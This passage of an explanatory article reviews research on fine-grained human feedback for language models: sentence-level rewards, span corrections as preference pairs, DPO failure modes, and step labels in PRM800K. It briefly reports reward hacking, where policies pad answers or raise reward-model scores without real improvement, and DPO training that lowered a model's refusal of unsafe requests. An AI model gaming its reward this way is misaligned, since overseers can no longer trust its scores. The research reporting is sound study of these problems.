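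In theory, the formula also encourages the policy to guess and pad. A relevant one-clause sentence with probability $p$ of being true receives $0.3 + 0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.2$ on average, so adding it raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being true. A true but irrelevant one-clause sentence receives +0.2. In practice, answers grew by only about 5% on the development set. One restraint is that the relevance model penalizes each irrelevant sub-sentence, so an irrelevant sentence with two clauses loses 0.6 and receives −0.1 in total even if it is true.

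### Better on each category, roughly even overall

Fine-grained RLHF has better automatic scores on the 948 test questions. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of text units that the reward models predict to be free of errors, and the completeness column gives the completeness reward model's average output.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers (the starting model) | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
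| Starting model plus preference RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Starting model plus fine-grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| Human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |

These scores come from the same three reward models that supplied the rewards in fine-grained training. Only the fine-grained policy was trained to score well on those models, so some of its lead may reflect only skill at raising their scores.

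The human evaluation is more trustworthy. Workers checked answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages after fine-grained RLHF than after preference RLHF. Compared with the starting model, preference RLHF had greatly reduced factual errors but made irrelevance and repetition worse.

The workers also compared the answers for overall quality. They preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, which makes 61 wins, 49 losses and 90 ties. A sign test drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction:

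$$p = 2\sum_{k=61}^{110}\binom{110}{k}\,2^{-110} \approx 0.29.$$

Two equally good policies would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with a true win rate of about 46% to 65% of the decided cases. If the true rate is the observed 55%, a study would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence on completeness is stronger, with 39 wins, 19 losses and a p-value of about 0.01.

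An even overall result still counts slightly in favor of fine-grained RLHF, because the preference policy was trained for overall quality. But this result gives anyone who cares only about which answer people like better little reason to switch.

### A test of location alone

The question-answering experiment simultaneously changes where the reward arrives, how many kinds of error it covers, and which human labels it comes from. The GPT-2 experiment, which aimed to make the model's text less toxic, changes fewer things. Both versions took their rewards from Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human toxicity ratings.

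Let $c_j$ be the classifier's toxicity score for the first $j$ sentences. The single reward for a text of $L$ sentences is $1 - c_L$. The sentence-level reward is the drop in toxicity that each sentence causes, $c_{j-1} - c_j$, and these add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}(c_{j-1}-c_j) = c_0 - c_L.$$

The two totals differ only by a constant, so before discounting, the policies had the same goal and source of feedback and differed only in when they received the reward.

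Wu and colleagues sampled four texts per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them. That score averaged 0.192 for GPT-2 without either reward, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. The sentence-level policy also wrote more fluent text, as measured by perplexity (9.77 against 11.75, where lower is better), and its toxicity fell faster during training.

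This is the study's best evidence that knowing where an error is helps, independently of knowing its type. The evidence is limited because the texts were at most 48 tokens long, the classifier that produced the rewards was also used for grading, and no person marked which sentences were toxic. The researchers also tuned the two runs separately, and the penalty for diverging from the starting model was three times as strong in the single-reward run. However, a weaker penalty normally lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent, and the sentence-level run did better on both measures.

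### Why the preference signal was weak

The preference reward model predicted the workers' choice on 57.2% of held-out pairs, barely better than chance. By the earlier calculation for noisy labels, that accuracy conveys about 0.015 bits per choice. The completeness model identified the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, after training on fewer than half as many pairs. Wu and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one kind of fault.

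That reading is only partly justified, because the completeness pairs weren't direct human judgments. The researchers matched the clauses in each worker's corrected rewrite to sentences in the passages. They did the same for four model answers, then ranked those answers by how much of the same material they covered. A ranking computed this way should be easier for a network to predict than human judgments, which vary with mood and taste. The researchers used the rewrites only for this ranking. They didn't train the policy to imitate the corrected answers, nor did they train it on preference pairs of an answer and its corrected version, which other researchers tried later.

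They also say that workers agreed more about each error category than about which answer was better, but don't give an agreement figure for preferences.

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 policies of three sizes with more and less accurate versions of the QA-FEEDBACK reward models, and the moderately accurate versions produced the best policies. This finding needs some caution because the models that graded the policies have the same accuracies as the original reward models, down to the decimal, and mislabel about three sub-sentences in ten on relevance. Still, a poor reward model can evidently improve a policy, since the one with 57.2% accuracy raised factuality from 0.749 to 0.781.

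*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides separate evidence that overall ratings miss factual errors in particular. Hosking et al. had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group check the same texts for ten kinds of error. They used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material lowered them much less, though these are arguably the faults a reader most needs to know about.

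Asking people to mark specific errors doesn't fully solve this. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error labels with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each error type. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text sounded assertive. Error labels from hurried annotators therefore carry some of the bias that makes preferences unreliable. This bias probably affected Wu and colleagues' workers less, because they had passed a test and could see the source passages.

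*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people overlook planted errors. The study changed one to three names, dates or figures in one answer from each of 100 pairs of similar long answers, and three people judged every pair. Excluding ties, they picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time. Overall, about 63% of judgments favored the more accurate answer, 19% favored the one with planted errors, and 18% were ties. GPT-4o with a web-search tool and a fact-checking procedure was right about 81% of the time.

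Reward models have a similar weakness. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 of them on long answers and found their performance lacking. Whether a model detected an error depended partly on the answer's length and the error's position.

### Reward models that compete

Splitting the reward by error type means deciding how much each type matters, and the types conflict. An answer that includes everything relevant tends to include things that aren't. Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time and trained again:

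| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Without the factuality model, it gave short answers that included made-up claims. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, it answered about $2 billion. The passage gives that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

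Small changes in the weights matter too. Of the three relevance weights reported, only 0.3 beats preference RLHF in every category. At 0.4, factuality on the test set drops to 0.760 and completeness to −0.231, both worse than preference RLHF. At 0.2, factuality rises to 0.860, but relevance falls to 0.425, which is worse than preference RLHF. The researchers chose 0.3 by searching for weights that let all three rewards rise during training.

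Adjustable reward weights have the advantage of letting a developer ask for shorter or fuller answers, but somebody has to choose the weights. In preference RLHF, annotators make this tradeoff between brevity and completeness implicitly each time they pick an answer.

Someone also has to design the error categories. Workers labeled highlighted passages using five categories, which the researchers later merged into two, and the instructions had to define "auxiliary information" and distinguish its major and minor forms. Even then, the relevance model performed poorly on that distinction. All 20 mistakes the researchers inspected involved background information that some readers would want and others wouldn't. The categories don't transfer easily to other tasks. Toxicity needed a single category, and the yes-or-no questions of Joshi and colleagues needed one for faulty logic. Labeling the steps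 of a mathematics solution avoids much of this work because a step can be marked right or wrong.

The amount of extra computation varies. Using three reward models added about 1% to training time in the question-answering experiment. *FoRAG* (2024), which extended the approach to long answers based on web searches, reports increases of 52% to 75% over a single reward in four of its five finer-grained settings and 3% in the fifth.

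### Later work, mostly without human labels

Researchers have reused QA-FEEDBACK mainly because its goals conflict. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used the data and the three reward models to study how one training method can balance several goals, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) used reward models of the same design. It hardly matters for these uses that annotators marked the exact sentence that was wrong.

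For factual errors, automatic checkers have largely replaced human annotators. Because a program can check every claim in every answer, developers can choose between partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards without adding human labor. Partial credit is attractive because an all-or-nothing reward treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the whole answer is right only 35% of the time. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) compared the two rewards on financial questions and found that partial credit produced more faithful answers and steadier training.

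Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result on general questions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which shares an author with the original fine-grained work. Their binary reward was 1 if a checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Their graded reward scored each answer by how many of its claims the documents supported. In long answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, the binary reward cut the share of false claims from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the graded reward cut it to 40.6%. The graded reward also lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9.

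The incentives help explain this. Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding a claim that is true with probability $q$ multiplies the chance of success by $q$, so a doubtful claim can't raise the expected reward. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A model could raise the graded reward with claims that were true but vague or irrelevant. However, turning the graded score into a binary one with a cutoff at 0.5 didn't fix the loss of quality, so the binary reward's success also depended partly on how its checker worked.

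Each of those rewards was a single number for a whole answer. *FactAlign* (2024) is closer to fine-grained RLHF because it attaches labels to sentences. An automatic checker splits each sentence into separate statements and labels the sentence good if a large enough share of them is correct. The policy then trains on these labels and a label for the full answer.

The gains have proved hard to repeat. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced *FactAlign* and four other methods. The published *FactAlign* model beat the model it started from by 2.68 points on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage. When they trained their own version, without part of the original data, it scored 2.64 points below its baseline, whereas the original paper had reported a 24.8-point gain. They then applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter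 model. *FactAlign* left the share of supported claims in biographies at 34.3%, compared with 35.1% before training, and no method brought a substantial improvement. They trained each method only once, and with less computation than the original papers used, so larger runs might do better.

They traced much of the trouble to the rewards, which favored length, brevity or format over accuracy. One method rewarded all claims that the evidence supported, even irrelevant ones, and 36% of its biographies contained true statements that didn't address the request. Wu and colleagues' policy also produced true but irrelevant statements when it was trained without the relevance model.

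## Corrected passages turned into preference pairs

Wu and colleagues did not pair their annotators' rewrites with the original answers, but other researchers have trained on such preference pairs. The label on each pair is still binary, but if someone corrected only the faulty passage, the differences between the two texts show where the error was and how it was fixed, unlike the differences between two independently written answers.

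Two studies tested this idea with human feedback, one on long answers about a document and the other on descriptions of images. Neither used reasoning chains in the strict sense, where steps lead to a final answer that someone can check.

### Marked passages and stepwise rewrites

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the faults and the model rewrite them. They collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about each document. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then wrote two answers to each question with the document in its prompt. Four annotators read both answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, selected reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer.

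The list of 19 reasons for disliking a passage grew out of a pilot study. A few concern accuracy, such as a factual error or a misrepresented source, and many concern style, such as wordiness or tone. None covers a conclusion that doesn't follow from the statements before it, which is a typical fault in a reasoning chain.

The resulting dataset has 277 annotated answers with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in all, or roughly 80 words per passage, so a mark often narrows a fault down only to a few sentences, which is less precise than Wu and colleagues' labels.

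Llama then received its own answer, the document and all of one annotator's marks and reasons, and rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. It could change nearby text to keep the answer coherent. Suppose an annotator dislikes two passages in an answer to the Genie question, one for a factual error and one for wordiness:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| $a^0$ (original) | Robin Williams voiced the Genie. He is still alive. He is a famous and very well-known celebrity. |
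| $a^1$ | Robin Williams voiced the Genie. He died in 2014. He was a famous and very well-known celebrity. |
| $a^2$ (final) | Robin Williams voiced the Genie. He died in 2014. He was a famous comedian. |

This chain can supply training pairs in three ways. "First edits" uses only $a^1$ over $a^0$, "full rewrites" uses $a^2$ over $a^0$, and "stepwise edits" uses both $a^1$ over $a^0$ and $a^2$ over $a^1$. Williams is dead in both $a^1$ and $a^2$, so the preference between them concerns only the wording.

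Marking passages and choosing an answer took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for an A/B choice alone. The increase is surprisingly small, since annotators highlighted about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair, which must take longer than 36 seconds. The highlighting may have replaced time they would otherwise have spent deliberating, because they had to read two long answers closely in either case. CH-Wang and colleagues don't explain how they timed the plain choices, so the two figures may also cover somewhat different work.

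Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the marks differ without conflicting, because nobody had to mark every fault and annotators might well endorse each other's marks if asked. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by asking the annotators.

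### What each kind of pair achieved

The researchers trained Llama on each kind of pair and had four people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. They converted the judgments into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the top model | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
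|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitation of full rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sampled | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

In human judgments, stepwise edits beat A/B choices by 169 points, an expected win rate of about 73%. The interval is 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%, which barely excludes a tie. There were 263 human judgments across 21 pairings of models, or about a dozen per pairing. GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts, which gave a win rate of 81%, with an interval of 77% to 84%. The advantage over A/B choices is therefore probably real, provided that GPT-4's judgments are a fair substitute for people's.

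It is much less clear that treating each correction separately helps. The model trained on full rewrites, which bundle all the corrections into one pair, trails the top model by 22 points. That gap corresponds to an expected 47% to 53% split and is well within the margin of error. Using more pairs didn't clearly help either, since a sample of 277 stepwise pairs did nearly as well as all 1,303.

Training on first edits led to clearly lower GPT-4 scores than training on the sampled stepwise edits, although both sets contain 277 pairs with one edit each. First edits provide only one repair per answer, always made to a text that still has its other faults. The sample includes repairs from every stage of the chain, so it probably covers a wider range of faults.

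Training the model to imitate the rewrites did not visibly improve it, and it scored 6 points below the untrained model. The same rewrites worked when paired with the originals, so the model seems to have learned from the contrast between the two versions. Joshi and colleagues trained only by imitation, so they could not have seen the effect of pairing.

### Why DPO can fail on nearly identical answers

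When CH-Wang and colleagues used standard DPO on the stepwise pairs, training could end in "catastrophic degeneration". DPO's loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred answer has become relative to the rejected one. The loss therefore falls even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

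A language model summarizes the text so far as a vector $h$ and has another vector $W_z$ for each possible next token $z$. The token's score is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. A DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, so whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out.

A toy model with two-number vectors shows what can happen. Let the first number stand for negation and the second for emphasis, and let $h$ start at $(2,-2)$. "No" minus "Never" is $(0,-1)$, so training lowers the second number and leaves the first alone. After a total movement of 6 units, $h$ is $(2,-8)$:

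| Token | Vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 2 | 84% | 2 | 50% |
| Never | (1, 1) | 0 | 11% | −6 | 0% |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | 4% | 2 | 50% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 2 to 8, so the loss has fallen as intended. But because both words are negative, the update contained no information about negation, and "Yes" gained because it is even less emphatic than "No".

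The same thing happens with full sentences. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate did not drop when they kept only the 5% of pairs in which the two answers' internal representations differed most.

Similar wording was not a good predictor of the problem. On two general preference datasets, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating two answers didn't indicate which pairs caused displacement. Their own measure did. It adds up the hidden vectors of each answer and calculates

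$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{+}_k,\ \sum_k h^{-}_k\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^{+}_k\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $+$ marks the preferred answer and $-$ the rejected one. Higher scores go with larger falls in the preferred answer's probability. A corrected passage might therefore be safe for DPO if it changes the model's representation enough. These datasets were not built from small corrections, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

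Corrected passages have a further difficulty, which *TAB-PO* (2026) describes in its analysis of near-identical outputs. As explained earlier, the gradient cancels over the words before the first edit. According to the paper, DPO therefore can't restore confidence in those words if the model was unsure of them. After the edit, identical words follow different text, so their gradients no longer cancel exactly and part of the update goes to words unrelated to the error. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trained on dialogue pairs with a few localized edits, found that strong updates to the preferred answer made the model drift on the shared text, and it links this drift to longer and more repetitive output.

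One remedy is to control which way the probabilities move. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed two losses for this purpose. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ of the preferred and rejected answers, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

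APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further, and is meant for models that already write better answers than the preferred ones in the data. *GAW-PO* (2026) scores each word of the rejected answer by how its gradient interacts with the gradients of preferred answers, and uses these scores to weight the update.

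### How much of the gain comes from the human marks

CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data. They kept APO-down for every kind of rewrite and DPO for A/B choices. Using different losses makes the comparison less controlled, but giving each method its best loss is fairer than using one loss for all of them, particularly because DPO can fail on rewrites.

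The starting points differed too. The rewrite models started from the version of Llama trained to imitate the full rewrites, while the A/B model started from the original Llama. Imitation had left the score almost unchanged (1377 against 1383), so the rewrite models did not start with better quality. They could still have been easier to train, because they had already been trained on the kind of text preferred in the pairs. The amount of A/B data is also uncertain. Each A/B choice compares two answers, so 277 annotated answers should yield about 139 choices, yet the published results list 277 pairs for the A/B model.

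A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't train a model on rewrites made without human marks. Llama might have improved its answers about as much if they had asked it to revise them without marks, or if another model had done the marking. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't tried automated marks, and they list testing without the ticked reasons as future work. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the location, the reason and the rewriting itself.

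D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment fills part of this gap, with no human feedback at all. They took 32,000 prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo either revise an answer by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choose between two of Llama's answers, or write a new answer that automatically counted as preferred. They trained Llama on each dataset with five methods and tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. These are the largest gains, in percentage points, for any method and any of 18 checkpoints:

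| Preferred answer | June 2024 test | August 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's revision of Llama's answer | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| The better of two Llama answers | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| A new answer by GPT-4 | 2.45 | 5.05 |

The first and last rows are the useful ones to compare because GPT-4 wrote the preferred text in both. Revising the answer beat replacing it on both tests, which supports the idea that a closer match between the two answers improves the signal. But the lead shrank from 5.2 points to 0.9, and on a third test, which uses a model to compare answers, choosing between Llama's own answers did better than revising them. The revisions also averaged 1,108 single-character edits per answer, so they weren't especially small.

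Different losses worked best in the two studies. On GPT-4's revisions, APO-zero gave the 7.65-point gain, while APO-down lowered the score at every checkpoint on both tests. On Llama's rewrites of its own answers, APO-down worked best. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' reasoning suggests that raising the probability of GPT-4's text helped because it was better than what Llama usually wrote. A model's own rewrites may be little better than what it would write anyway, especially after it has trained to imitate them. Whether a loss suits small edits may therefore depend on how much better the edited text is than the model's usual output.

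### Image descriptions corrected by hand

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people write the corrections themselves. They worked with models that answer questions about images, which at the time often described objects that weren't there. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives a clear account of why corrections might beat rankings. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

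$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the behavior people want, such as describing only what is in the picture. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, a feature that happens to go with preferred answers, such as a favorite word. Learning this bias leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want. $Y_n$ is noise, the many ways to phrase the same content. Noise doesn't mislead the model, but the model needs more examples to learn despite it. Correcting only the false segments should leave little besides $Y_p$. These three parts are a way of thinking about the data, and the researchers didn't measure them.

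Annotators corrected about 1,400 answers by a model called Muffin. An answer had 64 words on average and 2.65 corrected segments, most often about objects (41%), positions (20%) or numbers (17%). To direct training toward the corrections, Yu and colleagues replaced the log-probability of an answer in the DPO loss with a weighted version:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i\in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],$$

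with $\gamma = 5$ and $N$ equal to the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. If 10 of 60 tokens belong to corrected segments, their share of the total weight rises from 17% to 50%. Dividing by $N$ keeps long answers from scoring higher, but it also means that the shared opening of a pair no longer cancels exactly. When the correction has the larger $N$, the opening words get a slight push downward.

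The headline result is a 34.8% reduction in hallucination. That figure applies only to false objects, which annotators found in 33.6% of Muffin's test answers before training and 21.9% after. For hallucinations of every kind, the rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of 26%. The test had 146 questions, so the percentages convert easily into numbers of answers:

| Training | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a false object |
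|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 109 | 49 |
| Existing question-answering data only | 95 | 50 |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 84 | 32 |
| Corrections with weighted DPO | 81 | 32 |

Half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of short questions and answers about images, without any corrections. The improvement on objects came entirely from the corrections. The weighting made a difference of three answers, too few to show that it helps. Plain DPO didn't collapse here even though the pairs were similar, so near-identical pairs are a risk for DPO but don't always make it fail.

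Yu and colleagues also report that their model beat LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained with 10,000 human rankings. But LLaVA-RLHF was built on a different base model, with a later version of the language model inside Muffin, and was trained with PPO, so the comparison can't show that 1,400 corrections are more useful than 10,000 rankings.

For a fairer test, they trained Muffin on 2,200 hallucination-related rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. Training on only 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. This is better evidence that corrections need less data, but the comparison still favors them because they addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings had been collected for another model.

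### Who should write the correction?

The clearest measurement of the extra time corrections take comes from translation. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people to improve machine translations of TED talks from English into German, either by rewriting the sentence or by marking the wrong words. Correcting took about five times as long as marking. They then trained the translation system on roughly 1,000 sentences of each kind. Translation edit rate (TER) measures how much editing a translation needs to match a reference, so lower is better.

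| Feedback | TER |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| Marks on wrong words | 57.4 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |
| One score per sentence, derived from the marks | 57.6 |

For the same amount of labor, marks scored better than corrections (57.4 against 57.9, where lower is better), but corrections did somewhat better in human evaluation. Three raters preferred the system trained on corrections to the original for 49.1% of translations and preferred the original for 34.7%. For the system trained on marks, the figures were 43.0% and 36.4%.

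The method in the last row replaces the marks with a single weight for the whole sentence, based on the share of marked words, and performs almost as well. This weakens the case for locating errors, although a sentence has fewer words to divide credit among than a long answer or a chain of fifty steps.

Annotators can't highlight a missing word, and missing facts were the most common fault in Joshi and colleagues' data. Annotators also agreed less about how much of a sentence was wrong when they marked errors than when they corrected them (a Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, of 0.20 compared with 0.54).

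People who can rewrite a passage, by contrast, tend to change too much. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators found no fault in 26% of sentences when marking but left only 0.3% unchanged when correcting. Some of these edits replaced acceptable wording with other acceptable wording, which reintroduces the noise that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove.

Having the model rewrite the text saves this labor and keeps the wording close to what the model can produce, but the model can add only facts from its training or the document. If an annotator marks "he is still alive" as false and neither source gives Llama the year Williams died, the rewrite may contain a wrong year, which then becomes part of the preferred answer. A person writing the correction can supply the missing year. CH-Wang and colleagues checked that each edit changed one place, but acknowledge that an edit may not improve the answer.

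But training a model on text that goes beyond its abilities can also do harm. Yu and colleagues trained their model to imitate 1,200 detailed image descriptions by the stronger GPT-4V. Their model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3% because it had learned to give details that it couldn't reliably see.

### Corrections that users make anyway

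People who use AI to write emails, code or medical notes edit its output for their own purposes, and these edits could provide corrections without hired annotators. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit supplies an example to imitate, a preference pair and a quantity to minimize (the amount of editing).

They tested imitation and DPO with Llama 3.1 8B and a larger model that played the user, editing 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails to suit hidden preferences. After training, they measured how much editing the simulated user still did, relative to the length of the answer. In these figures the user applied all of the preferences at once:

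| Training | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| DPO on the pairs | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.34 |

DPO alone made the summaries worse than no training. DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers had searched for good settings, and the published scores would be worse if the repetition hadn't been cut off. Adding imitation to the loss directly trains the model to keep the edited text likely, which DPO alone doesn't do. But DPO alone did better than the combination when the simulated user applied only some of the preferences to each training email, scoring 0.34 against 0.49 (lower is better).

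Real users provide corrections less reliably. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) studied 53,600 edits by 1,141 programmers. The programmers abandoned 31% of the AI's suggestions within 15 minutes, which gives no more information than a thumbs-down. Edits changed what the code does in 56% of the snapshots and improved its quality, for example by fixing syntax errors, in 14%. Many of the edits may therefore reflect a change in what the programmer wanted rather than a mistake by the model.

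Users also know things that the model doesn't. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical visits after clinicians had edited them. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain something the model could not have known, such as a test result missing from its input. Training a model to produce such a note teaches it to make up such details.

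One proposal is to split each edited note into single changes, undo those that the model's input doesn't support or that reflect one clinician's personal style, and train on what remains. Because real edits are private, the proposal was tested on hospital summaries with edits that GPT-5.5 simulated from clinicians' own versions. Training on all the edits brought the model's summaries closer to the clinicians' but added unsupported statements. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported statements.

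## Labelling the first wrong step in mathematics solutions

Labellers can mark the steps of a mathematics solution right or wrong without rewriting the solution or listing its faults. OpenAI collected the largest human dataset of error locations, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to test whether reward models learn more from step feedback than from outcome feedback.

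A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, for 12,000 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. A step reward model, which most researchers call a process reward model or PRM, predicts after each step whether that step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used both only to pick the best of many finished solutions. They never trained a policy on the scores, so their results show how well each reward model judges solutions, but not what a policy would learn from it.

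### Three labels, up to the first mistake

Labelers saw the problem, the correct final answer and one solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct, was easy to check and moved the solution forward. They marked it neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress. They marked every other step negative, including true statements that skipped too much work for a reader to check. To qualify, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

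One problem describes a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and asks for the numerator. The answer is 14. Here is an invented wrong solution, with invented scores from a step reward model:

| Step | Human label | Predicted chance that the step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator $x$, so the denominator is $3x-7$ | Positive | 0.99 |
| 2. Then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | Positive | 0.98 |
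| 3. Cross-multiplying gives $5x = 6x-7$ | Negative | 0.10 |
| 4. So $x = 7$ | None | 0.60 |

Labeling ends at step 3, where the 7 should be 14. Step 4 follows from step 3 but is false, so neither "right" nor "wrong" would describe it well. Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first error. One was to keep the comparison with outcome feedback simple. Both kinds of feedback show that this solution contains a mistake, and step feedback adds only the location of the first one, which is at most 2 bits for four steps. (Negative labels don't include the kind of error, which other researchers later added.) The other reason was that the two kinds of label take about the same work when no program can check the final answer, because a person has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong. A program can check the answers in MATH, so outcome labels take far less work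 there.

To compare solutions, the researchers multiplied the step scores $r_i$ of each one:

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{K} r_i = 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.10 \times 0.60 \approx 0.06.$$

If step 3 had the correct equation and scored 0.95, and step 4 gave 14 and scored 0.97, the product would be 0.89. Multiplying makes sense because labeling stops at the first error. Every labeled step in the training data therefore follows only correct steps, so $r_i$ estimates the chance that step $i$ is correct given that all earlier steps are. The product of these conditional chances is the chance that the whole solution is correct.

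Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions. Four steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of 0.92, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty, but it solved three fewer of the 500 test problems.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

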